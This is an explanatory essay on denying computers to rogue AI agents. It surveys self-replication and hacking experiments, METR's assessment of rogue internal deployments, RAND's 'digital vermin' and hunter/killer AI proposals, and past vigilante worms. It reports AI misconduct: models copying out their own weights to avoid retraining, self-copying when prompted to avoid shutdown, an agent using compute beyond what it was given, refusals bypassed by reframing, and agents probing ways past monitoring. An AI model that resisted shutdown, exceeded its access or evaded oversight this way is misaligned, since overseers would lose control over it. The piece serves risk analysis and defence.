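# Should defenders use their own AI agents to deny resources to rogue ones?

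## What is a rogue AI agent, and could one take computers for itself?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Companies already use agents to write software, run experiments and answer customers. A rogue AI agent is one that no one controls, including its developer and user. Researchers worry most about an agent that leaves the computers where its developer runs it, sets up working copies of itself on other machines and keeps running there, because nobody could then stop it by switching off one server. Setting up such a copy is called self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, requires the copy to be a complete, functional replica on another machine, made without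 human supervision.

An AI agent is a program, so it needs a computer to run on. Defenders can therefore try to keep computers, money and accounts out of a rogue agent's reach, which is what "resource denial" means. Most of this is ordinary security work, such as closing holes in software or declining to rent machines to a suspicious customer. Some researchers have suggested going much further and sending out defensive AI agents to fix, occupy or clean the computers that a rogue one would use, in some versions without asking their owners. That suggestion raises hard problems of law and control, and past attempts at similar things give some idea of how it might go. It also assumes that a rogue agent could get hold of computers at all, which needs checking first.

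### What an agent needs in order to keep running

To run anywhere, an agent needs model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough compute (processors and memory) can run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a disk from an ordinary electronics shop. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models, so an agent built on one can easily get its own weights. An agent built on a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, would have to get the weights out of the company that holds them or run a different model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must sign off on access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), so the agent would have to get past that rule.

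A rogue agent's second need is compute, though it needs less than people tend to assume. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A rogue agent would therefore need only a handful of good machines rather than its own data center, plus another handful for each additional copy running at the same time.

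There are two ways to get those machines. The agent can pay for them, which takes an income and an account with a cloud company in somebody's name, and which leaves billing records. Or it can break into machines that belong to other people. A stolen machine costs nothing to rent, but its owner may notice the load, wipe the disk and close the hole. A defender who repairs every vulnerable server in the world has done nothing about an agent that pays its bills, and a cloud company that checks every customer's identity has done nothing about an agent living on hijacked servers. (There is a halfway case, an agent that holds no weights and works through a paid connection to a model on some company's servers. The company can end that by closing the account, provided it knows which account to close.)

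### The range of denial measures

Defenders can choose from many measures, and the main distinction among them is whether a computer's owner has agreed to what the defender does on it.

| Measure | What the defender does | Owner's consent | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding one's own systems | Locks up weights, accounts and machines, and watches for intruders | Not at issue: the defender is the owner | Before and after |
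| Refusing service | Declines to rent out compute, move money or keep an account open | Not at issue: the defender owns the service | Rules before, refusals after |
| Patching with consent | Closes security holes in software whose owners have agreed to the change | Yes | Mostly before |
| Patching without consent | Closes the holes on other people's computers unasked | No | Before or after |
| Occupying machines | Uses up capacity on other people's computers so that a rogue agent finds none free | No, in the disputed versions | Before or after |
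| Attacking the agent | Finds the rogue agent's copies and disables or removes them | No, unless the owner or a court allows it | After |

The last column matters nearly as much as the consent column. "Before" means before any rogue agent has appeared. The defender then has time, but does not know which machines an agent would want, so every vulnerable machine is a candidate. Entering those machines without permission means intruding on a great many people to prevent something that may never reach them. After an agent has appeared, the defender has a definite target and a much better excuse, but much less time. Some measures also become less effective. A patch (a change to software that closes a security hole) keeps an intruder out of a clean machine, but does not by itself remove one that is already there.

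### From scenario to measurement

In 2023, researchers gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the abilities a model would need to spread on its own. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, described a threat model called rogue replication. According to Air, Volkov and colleagues in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Barnett, drawing on the same account, writes that such agents might acquire compute, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cautions that some systems able to do all this might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

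In 2024 this was still hypothetical, because models could not complete every step. AI companies have since given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies, which is slightly odd because models have become better at it in tests. Anthropic's policy at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, then in 2024 reduced it to a "checkpoint", and in 2026 removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Air and colleagues note that the success rate the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

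AISI also made the first broad attempt to break the ability to self-replicate into parts. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues identified four abilities a model would need: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a working copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time outside human control. They tested leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families, in a sealed environment with simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants. The researchers concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

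Which tasks the models failed matters more for resource denial than how many they failed. According to the summary that accompanied AISI's *RepliBench*, models were good at some of the steps in paying for computers. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity check that a bank or payment company would run. They also struggled to set up copies that would last, and to get model weights past more realistic defenses. Some of these results are surely out of date, and AISI itself expected the identity-check scores to improve with the next image generators. Earning money legitimately seems to be harder. In a 2026 test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to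 make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four runs.

According to AISI, a model that can't do the separate tasks in such a test probably can't do the whole job, but one that can do them all may still fail to combine them. Allowing ten tries is also generous, because an agent that failed nine times in front of a working security team would be unlikely to get a tenth.

### Models that break in and copy themselves

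In 2025, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai showed an open-weight model copying itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether an agent could gain that access itself. They placed an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web server on another, gave the agent a single prompt telling it to break in and install a copy of a model there, and then left it alone. They counted a run as a success if the copy on the second machine answered requests.

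Among runs in which the model did not refuse the task, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48, or 33%. It runs on a single data-center GPU that rents for a dollar or two an hour. A larger Qwen model managed 19%. Closed models cannot reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install the larger Qwen model instead. Their success rates rose sharply within a year, from 6% with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% with Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Some models often refused (the larger Qwen declined 77 of 124 runs), but reframing the request often got around the refusals, and the researchers point out that anyone with the weights can train them away.

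The copies could also break into further machines and copy themselves there. In a demonstration across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, Qwen3.6-27B got from the first to the last in 2 hours 41 minutes, breaking into each new machine through a different security hole, with no human help after the first prompt. In a more controlled version of the experiment, using the larger Qwen model, success fell with each hop, to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. An agent with a 6% success rate would make a copy about once every seventeen tries if it could keep trying without consequences, but it might never succeed if each failure raised an alarm. The experiment had no alarms, so it did not test whether they would stop an agent.

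The biggest gap in the study, which Air and colleagues acknowledge, is that its test conditions were easier than real ones. Each target had one easily exploited vulnerability and none of the further defenses a real company would have, such as firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection. Each also stored the login details for the underlying machine where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. The agent was told which machine to attack. Outside the test it would have to find its own targets, and only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have GPUs with enough memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines that are also reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck. I think this is a stronger reason than the difficulty of the break-in itself to doubt that these success rates carry over.

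That scarcity means defenders have relatively few machines to protect first. Barnett notes that a small number of large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, although the number of chips elsewhere is growing.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, found a partial way around the shortage. A worm is malicious software that spreads through a network by itself, and theirs runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over. Captured machines that can run a model handle the worm's reasoning, and the others extend its reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in fifteen week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as many as seven generations. These trials ran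 far longer than Palisade's, which lasted a few hours. But the network was vulnerable by design and the researchers deliberately left out stealth, so the trials show how far such a worm spreads when nobody is looking for it. According to the same paper, patching, isolating machines, dividing up a network and cancelling stolen passwords would all still interrupt the worm's spread.

### Could cheap devices do instead?

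If a rogue agent could run on household gadgets, the scarcity of GPU servers would matter much less. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argued in October that this may be only months away. At Anthropic, they tested small models on devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 could do the whole sequence in a simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

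The details are less alarming than the headline result. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that fifteen networked boxes, at about $55 each, ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens a second. That is about 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) an hour, and an agent may need many thousands to work its way into one unfamiliar device. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. In the spreading test, GLM-5.2 reached all 8 emulated devices in 4 of 5 trials, but the devices had an entry point with no password. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

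The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics went further, objecting that the tests do not show self-replication at all because the model in control ran somewhere else during the experiments. That is a fair objection to the spreading test, but it does less to weaken the finding that a model of useful size will run, very slowly, on about $825 worth of TV boxes. This finding complicates resource denial because most owners of TV boxes do not know that their devices need a patch, whereas GPU servers mostly belong to companies with staff who can install one.

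### Rogue agents inside AI companies

An agent that already works inside a company with many GPUs does not have to break in to use them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. The report concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment.

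METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company was determined to shut it down. Their weakness was in judging which plans would work. 80,000 Hours reports that a METR researcher at Anthropic drew up 32 strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, half of them good and half bad, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The researcher thought that a model trying anything substantial would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

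This is the most realistic of the assessments, since it concerns real companies with real monitoring, and it is the only one that examines in earnest whether a rogue agent could survive for long. But companies could redact private information or drop out without public disclosure, and METR admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor important to the conclusion. The findings also describe models from February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Finally, an AI company is unusually well placed to stop a rogue agent because it owns every machine involved and can search or switch off any of them without asking for consent. A defender would have none of these advantages against an agent spread over thousands of strangers' computers.

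### Would an agent try?

Almost all of these experiments told the model to replicate. There is less evidence that a model would do so unprompted. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", which hint fairly strongly at copying. In another experiment, which Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI reports no spontaneous attempts in its tests. METR knew of no agent taking egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

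METR did find a more ordinary motive. Agents have limited compute, and training rewards them for finishing the task, or for appearing to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a password for a particular model. When it found that the account had run out of credit, it searched online for a free model and used that instead. The agent took compute beyond what its instructions provided, just to finish its work. This was not an escape, but it suggests that a rogue agent need not care about its own survival to start collecting machines.

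The motive can also come from a person. Air and colleagues treat the deliberate release of an AI worm, by criminals or a government, as a threat alongside agents acting on their own initiative. The experiments fit deliberate release better, since each began with a person's instruction. Someone might release a worm on purpose and then lose control of it by accident. A worm that its author can no longer recall is a rogue agent by the definition above, and it creates the same problem for the owner of an infected server whatever the author intended.

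### Has it happened?

Models entered real organizations' systems in 2026, several of them during tests that had gone wrong. The best-known case is the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, took the attack as a sign that an escape could happen soon. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the same case to distinguish kinds of activity that news reports had conflated. Agents have broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to contain them, but full escape and the infiltration of a company by its own agents were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote on 9 October 2026.

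There is thus no confirmed case of an agent living on computers it took for itself, outside anyone's control. This is stronger evidence against a large population of copies than against a single one. A large and growing population would use a lot of electricity and bandwidth, and because the machines' owners pay for both, somebody would probably notice. A single copy on a neglected server could more easily go unnoticed. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an ordinary intrusion, while one of their agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. An administrator who found an unfamiliar model running on a server would still have to work out whether a person had put it there.

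## What have people proposed that defenders' own agents should do?

The fullest public account of sending AI programs into other people's computers to fight a rogue AI is about two pages in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy institute RAND. Other writers use terms that can sound similar, such as "defensive AI" and "countermeasures", but most of them mean programs that would run on the defender's own machines or on machines whose operators had chosen to install them.

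### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer starts from an emergency far worse than anything in the experiments so far. A rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and authorities have concluded that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. It may be able to keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone to counter it quickly and worldwide. He deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to one data center, which make up much of what a defender would try first.

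He considers his two AI tools only for use once a rogue AI is loose and disaster is under way or very close. His paper therefore gives no support to filling the world's spare computers in advance in case a rogue AI tries to use them. It also doesn't cover a single copy running on a neglected server, unless that copy threatens something much larger.

Digital vermin would be self-copying programs that spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, whose original concept was of digital organisms that "went feral" and jumped from a simulation into real computers. Vermeer likens releasing digital vermin to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that a new species is taking over. He also compares them to cryptojacking, in which malicious software uses a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency,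 except that digital vermin would run useless calculations instead. In both cases, the owner would notice a slow machine and a higher electricity bill.

For this to work, the vermin would have to break into computers, stay there, and modify themselves well enough to settle on unfamiliar machines and hold out against the rogue AI. Vermeer largely assumes they could break in, since that ability would presumably already exist in a world with such a rogue AI. He is much less sure they could compete, because a sufficiently capable opponent might adapt faster and wipe them out. He adds in a footnote that the plan assumes the rogue AI has not already protected its machines against them. If it has, the vermin can fill only the computers that the rogue AI has not yet taken, which limits its growth but leaves it everything it already has.

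Vermeer would ideally include an off switch so that someone could halt the vermin when the crisis was over, but he treats it as optional. In an emergency, impeding the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. A rogue AI that discovered the switch could also use it to turn the vermin off. Any stop command carries this risk, because it has to work on every copy, and the rogue AI may share a machine with some of the copies and be free to study how they work. Without a switch, though, defenders would be releasing a program that copies and changes itself and that nobody can recall, and those traits are most of what makes a rogue agent alarming. Much simpler self-spreading programs, sent out to repair computers, have already caused trouble that their authors did not intend.

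Hunter/killer AI would have the more precise job of spreading to the computers that the rogue AI occupies and removing it from them. Vermeer says that, besides being able to break in, it would need to be capable of disrupting or eradicating an adaptable opponent with a lot of compute, and it would have to stay under human control or reliably share human aims. He suspects that no system could meet both conditions. A rogue AI can try anything immediately, without approval, so a hunter that has to wait for approval or keep to a list of permitted actions may lose. A hunter with the same independence might win, but its makers would then have a second powerful system that they could not be sure of stopping. Vermeer considers adding a separate AI to keep the hunter within bounds, but sees the same problem, since the guardrails might make the hunter too weak to compete.

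Vermeer calls both programs "tool AI", which he defines as narrow models whose agency their makers have removed or restricted. The label fits them poorly, because the vermin rewrite themselves and the hunter may need to be as independent as a rogue AI.

Some kinds of control would probably weaken a hunter less than others. It would be much slower if a person had to approve each step. Restricting it to an agreed set of computers would not slow it down on those computers, but would leave the rogue AI safe everywhere else. The effect of control on a hunter's strength therefore depends partly on how many computer owners have agreed to let it in, which Vermeer does not discuss.

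He does see one advantage for the defenders. The rogue AI would have to find and break into computers, whereas a hunter could have whole data centers set aside for it. That might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, assuming that more compute brings more capability. Up to a point it does, since a defender with more compute can run more copies and let each one reason for longer. But the advantage is greatest against a weak rogue with little compute. Vermeer's scenario allows for an AI that is already deeply integrated with important systems, and such an AI might be running in the data centers that the defenders were counting on.

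### Compared with an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer compares these tools with two other emergency measures and finds serious problems with both. In one, the United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse before it reached the computers inside, and data centers may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, but people need the grid too, including to fight the rogue AI. The detonations would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable at all.

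Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, and probably incomplete. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks that disrupting the systems that route traffic and look up addresses would be more feasible than physically disconnecting everything. But this would still require control of many organizations, some of them abroad, and a clever AI might get around the disruption. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI. People would then have to remove it from every machine, without the internet to help them organize the work.

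Compared with these weak alternatives, Vermeer judges the AI tools relatively more likely to be effective and less damaging to infrastructure, but he calls them "highly speculative" and doesn't recommend that anyone build them. He concludes that existing technical options are unlikely to offer a reliable answer, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which people playing senior US security officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

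If a government used several of these measures, Vermeer suggests releasing the AI tools first, then restricting the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading again, and using the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. One practical reason for this order, which he does not spell out, is that tools that travel over the internet need to do so before it is restricted.

### Removing what is left after containment

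Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, would use the same tools mainly at a later stage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a catastrophic incident into containment and "threat neutralization". In containment, authorities cut a rogue AI off from the data centers, networks, robots, factories and power it needs to operate worldwide. In neutralization, they get rid of the AI itself before turning those things back on. If they skip neutralization, he warns, the threat may return at nearly its old strength, because an AI that expected containment could have left dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices.

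Gruetzemacher thinks defenders should consider hunter/killer AI and digital vermin for containment, as Vermeer proposes, but expects them to be more valuable in neutralization. He reasons that switching off a data center takes away a rogue AI's compute at once, while a program that has to spread and fight its way from machine to machine takes longer. He also suggests that digital vermin's competition for resources might help locate the rogue AI. He shares Vermeer's main worry, writing that an effective hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. He describes all such tools as hypothetical.

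Moving the tools to this later stage has consequences that he does not discuss. If authorities have contained the rogue AI by cutting networks, a hunter can't use those networks to spread. People would have to install it machine by machine, or release it as they reconnected the networks, which would bring the owners back into the process. Gruetzemacher recommends that data centers restart in a "safe mode" for checks until someone has verified that the threat is gone. A hunter that ran during those checks would have the operator's permission, so it would not need to break in. The rogue AI would also have lost most of its freedom to act, so the hunter's makers could restrict the hunter more. The case for entering without consent would then apply mostly to devices whose owners did not respond or did not know there was anything to check.

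Gruetzemacher is less clear about how drastic a measure these tools would be. He sorts containment measures into three classes of severity:

- Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data center.
- Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure in some serious way, for instance by shutting down parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and production on a large scale and accept catastrophic side effects.

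In his table of measures, he puts "countermeasure AI" in Class 0, alongside closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. In a footnote, however, he puts Vermeer's tool AI in Class 1 and says it is beyond the paper's scope.

The discrepancy matters because more severe measures need approval from higher up. A company could take many Class 0 measures itself, whereas Class 1 includes coordinated international action. Gruetzemacher may mean a program confined to one facility by "countermeasure AI" and a program that spreads across the internet by "tool AI", but he does not say so. A program that copies itself around the world does not belong in a class limited to one data center. Anyone turning this framework into an emergency plan would have to resolve the discrepancy first. Otherwise, the plan might list "deploy countermeasure AI" among the mild measures that a junior official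 could approve.

### Defensive AI that need not enter anyone's computer

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern machine learning, had earlier made a broader case for fighting AI with AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he argued that regulation would reduce the chance of a rogue AI but not eliminate it, because some countries would have weak rules and some people would ignore the rules even where they were strong. Humanity would therefore need a "Plan B". He reasoned that if the enemy is smarter than people, it seems logical to get help that is also smarter than people.

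Most of his essay is about who should build this help. He proposed a network of nonprofit labs in several democracies, funded largely by governments but independent of them. The labs would share an umbrella organization and a single mission of defending humanity. They would share their progress with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else, so that neither criminals nor a rogue AI could study them. Their rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. If one lab accidentally produced a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs at least as capable, instead of becoming the dominant power on the planet.

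Bengio's main doubt was whether anyone could build such defenders safely. He wrote that nobody knew how to make an AI system guaranteed not to develop harmful goals, and that a defensive AI might itself go rogue, either because its operators lost control or because someone seized it. A network of labs offers some protection against both, but labs that share their methods may also share their mistakes, so their defensive AIs could all have the same flaw. Secrecy makes such a flaw harder for outsiders to find. Bengio has also remained concerned about who holds power. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he lists the concentration of power among strong actors as a category of catastrophic risk, alongside loss of control to rogue AIs.

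He says very little about what the defensive AIs would do. His examples of threats include armies of AI trolls on social media and millions of coordinated computer viruses, and he notes that several governments might have to deploy the defenses together because viruses cross borders. None of this is a proposal to enter private computers. His argument would apply just as well to AIs that only wrote patches or detected intrusions.

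In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022), then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a dilemma in which a careful AI developer may cause a catastrophe if it moves too fast, or let someone less cautious cause one if it moves too slowly. Part of his answer is "defensive deployment". The careful developer holds its systems back until they are safe enough, then deploys them quickly so that they are already helping to protect the world when a less careful developer's AI appears. This argument for early defenses does not depend on entering anyone's computer without permission.

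Combining Karnofsky's timing with Vermeer's methods would make a much more aggressive policy, in which defensive agents spread through other people's computers before any rogue AI had appeared. Neither proposes this. Vermeer justifies intrusion by an emergency that would not yet exist, and Karnofsky's argument for acting early relies on the defensive systems being safe, which Vermeer doubts would be true of a hunter strong enough to defeat a rogue AI.

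The "digital immune system" is the most practical of these ideas, and parts of it already exist. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that the United States relies too heavily on restricting chip exports and on AI companies' own safeguards, and should add AI that actively defends the systems it runs in. Such a program learns what normal activity looks like, flags departures from it and tries to contain them. Banks already use such programs to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri would extend the approach to laboratories that make DNA to order and to power grids, where a program could notice unusual activity at a substation before equipment was damaged.

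This proposal requires consent, because an operator has to install the program, so Nouri worries about adoption. He wants defensive tools that small organizations can easily use, independent tests showing that the tools work, and public support for school systems and local utilities that could not manage alone. The programs would handle sensitive data deep inside critical infrastructure, and an attacker who took them over would gain the same access, so he also warns that their makers would have to protect them against tampering.

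A defender can also set traps on its own network. Security teams have long used honeypots, decoy computers that look worth attacking but hold nothing of value. An AI agent that attacks one reveals itself and wastes its effort. Since an agent acts on what it reads, a defender might also plant text in the decoy that misleads it or makes it give up. Traps only work on agents that come to them, though, and a capable agent may learn to ignore the planted text. A hunter/killer AI would instead go looking for the rogue, which is its main attraction but also the reason it would end up on other people's computers.

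### Which proposals do without consent?

| Proposal | Where the defensive program would run | Does it involve entering computers without consent? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital vermin (Vermeer) | On any computer that the rogue AI might use | Yes | After a rogue AI has appeared |
| Hunter/killer AI (Vermeer) | On computers that the rogue AI occupies | Yes | After a rogue AI has appeared |
| The same tools for final removal (Gruetzemacher) | On computers that may still hold copies | Left open | Mainly after containment |
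| AI from public-interest labs (Bengio) | Not specified | Not proposed | Research before, use against a rogue AI |
| Defensive deployment (Karnofsky) | Not tied to particular computers | Not proposed | Before |
| Digital immune system (Nouri) | On systems whose operators install it | No | Before and during an attack |
| Decoys | On the defender's own network | No | Before and during an attack |

Vermeer never discusses whether the computers' owners would give permission, but his requirements make clear that the tools would enter some computers without it. He requires both tools to be able to break in, which would be unnecessary if every owner had invited them. His ecosystem comparison makes the omission easier to overlook, because pests in the wild compete for food that no one owns, while digital vermin would occupy computers that all have owners, including some that run hospitals.

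The proposals that respect consent protect only the systems of people who take part, but a rogue AI would do best on machines that nobody looks after. A utility may install Nouri's immune system while thousands of forgotten servers and TV boxes go without. Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI could reach those machines, which is their one advantage over a voluntary program. Vermeer's doubts about whether the tools would work or stay under control still apply.

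Vermeer has also worked on a different approach with Heitzenrater. Their *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* starts from the observation that even a superintelligent AI would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. According to Gruetzemacher, the aim is to build security on those limits, so that an AI has to fall back on attacks that carry a serious risk of failure or detection, such as trying to persuade people. Defenders would not have to outwit it on a stranger's computer. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defenses able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one directed by a criminal or a hostile state, whereas a hunter trained to recognize one rogue AI might not work against another. However, somebody has to harden each system, and the owner of a forgotten server is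 the least likely to do it.

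## What happened when programs were sent to clean or lock other people's computers?

Nobody has publicly tried digital vermin or a hunter/killer AI, so the closest evidence comes from much simpler programs. For more than twenty years, hobbyists, vigilantes and police forces have used such programs to change software on computers whose owners had not asked them to. None of the programs could reason or adapt as an AI agent can, and few faced active resistance. We can therefore learn more from them about side effects than about how a contest between two AIs would end.

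### Welchia, the worm that installed a patch

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was infecting Windows computers around the world. About a week later, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), without anyone's permission. Welchia removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the hole that Blaster used. The author programmed Welchia to delete itself in 2004.

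The repair work caused much of the damage. According to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*, the traffic could bring down a network when too many of its PCs downloaded the patch at once. The best-documented trouble was at the US Navy and Marine Corps, where web services on 50,000 PCs nearly stopped, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cites a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and thinks this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

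Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) gives a milder account, in which many users lost email and internet access but the network did not fully crash and people could still use the programs on their own desktops. This account comes from officials and the network's main contractor, who had some reason to play down the trouble. Even in this account, a program meant to help caused a lot of disruption.

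Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability a month before Welchia arrived, and the Navy had been testing it and was about to install it. Route Fifty reasonably takes this as a lesson in patching faster, but the case also shows that an unpatched computer does not always have a negligent owner. Large organizations test patches because patches sometimes break things, and Welchia's author could not know which owners were a few days from installing the patch themselves.

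Welchia had one advantage over most of its successors because its repair lasted. It installed Microsoft's own patch, which stayed on the machine after the worm was gone.

### Vigilantes in household devices

Later vigilantes targeted routers, cameras and video recorders, whose owners rarely update them and often don't know that an intruder is using them. An independent researcher found a vigilante program, Linux.Wifatch, on his router in 2014. The security company Symantec (2015) monitored it for several months and estimated that it was running on tens of thousands of devices.

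Wifatch removed several known families of malware and shut off a remote-access service that other intruders could use. In its place, it left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the firmware (built-in software). It set one make of video recorder to restart every week. Symantec guessed that Wifatch's author could not protect these recorders properly and was relying on the restarts to clear out any malware.

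Symantec saw no malicious use of Wifatch, but it did find back doors through which the author could have run almost any command. A signature check was supposed to keep everyone else out. In published answers to questions about the project, the author wrote that owners could trust the author's intentions, but that this didn't help them because somebody might steal the key or, more likely, find a bug that let anyone in. On whether people should trust the author, the answer was "Of course not, you should secure your device." The author also agreed that an ethical program should ask before acting, which Wifatch did not do.

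Resetting a device removed Wifatch, but Symantec warned that the device might then be infected again. Most owners would never have read the message about passwords, because people seldom log in to a router that seems to be working.

Hajime, which appeared in October 2016, was larger. Kaspersky, another security company, counted almost 300,000 infected devices in 2017. Hajime closed off several routes that rival programs used, and it displayed a note in which its unknown author claimed to be securing the systems. Researchers never caught it attacking anyone. But its author could have sent it new instructions at any time, and its protection lasted only until the device restarted.

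In November 2016, BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, began a much harsher project called "Internet Chemotherapy". According to Silicon UK, Janit0r said BrickerBot first tried to secure a device without harming it, and that disabling was a "plan B" for devices that probably could not be secured. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* explains that BrickerBot overwrote a device's storage with random data. Owners then had to reinstall the firmware, if they could, or buy a new device.

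Janit0r claimed to have disabled 200,000 devices by January 2017, more than 2 million by late April and over 10 million by December, when he or she retired. Nobody else has confirmed these figures. *BrickerBot*, an analysis by the security company F5, explains that outsiders would need the project's data to check them. F5 had noticed a lull in attacks on household devices that year and suspected that vigilantes were responsible, which fits the claim but doesn't prove it. F5 also calls 10 million devices "barely a blip" next to the 8.4 billion that one forecast expected to be in use in 2017. That comparison somewhat understates BrickerBot's effect, because most of the 8.4 billion were probably never easy targets. The share of vulnerable devices it disabled would be a better measure, but nobody knows it.

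BrickerBot harmed innocent people who owned badly made routers. Janit0r published a list of outages at internet providers, claiming credit for them, and also claimed a part in a mass disruption at Deutsche Telekom in November 2016. F5 points out that an owner may replace a ruined device with one that is just as insecure, and so pay for a new device without being any safer. Janit0r also put BrickerBot's source code online, and other criminals could profit from it, according to Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*.

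BrickerBot came closest to pure resource denial of all the programs in the record, since a router that no longer works is useless to a botnet (a large set of computers that an intruder secretly controls) or to a rogue AI. The router's owner can't use it either. Digital vermin would also make every machine they occupied less useful to its owner, though to a lesser degree.

### Criminals also lock the door behind them

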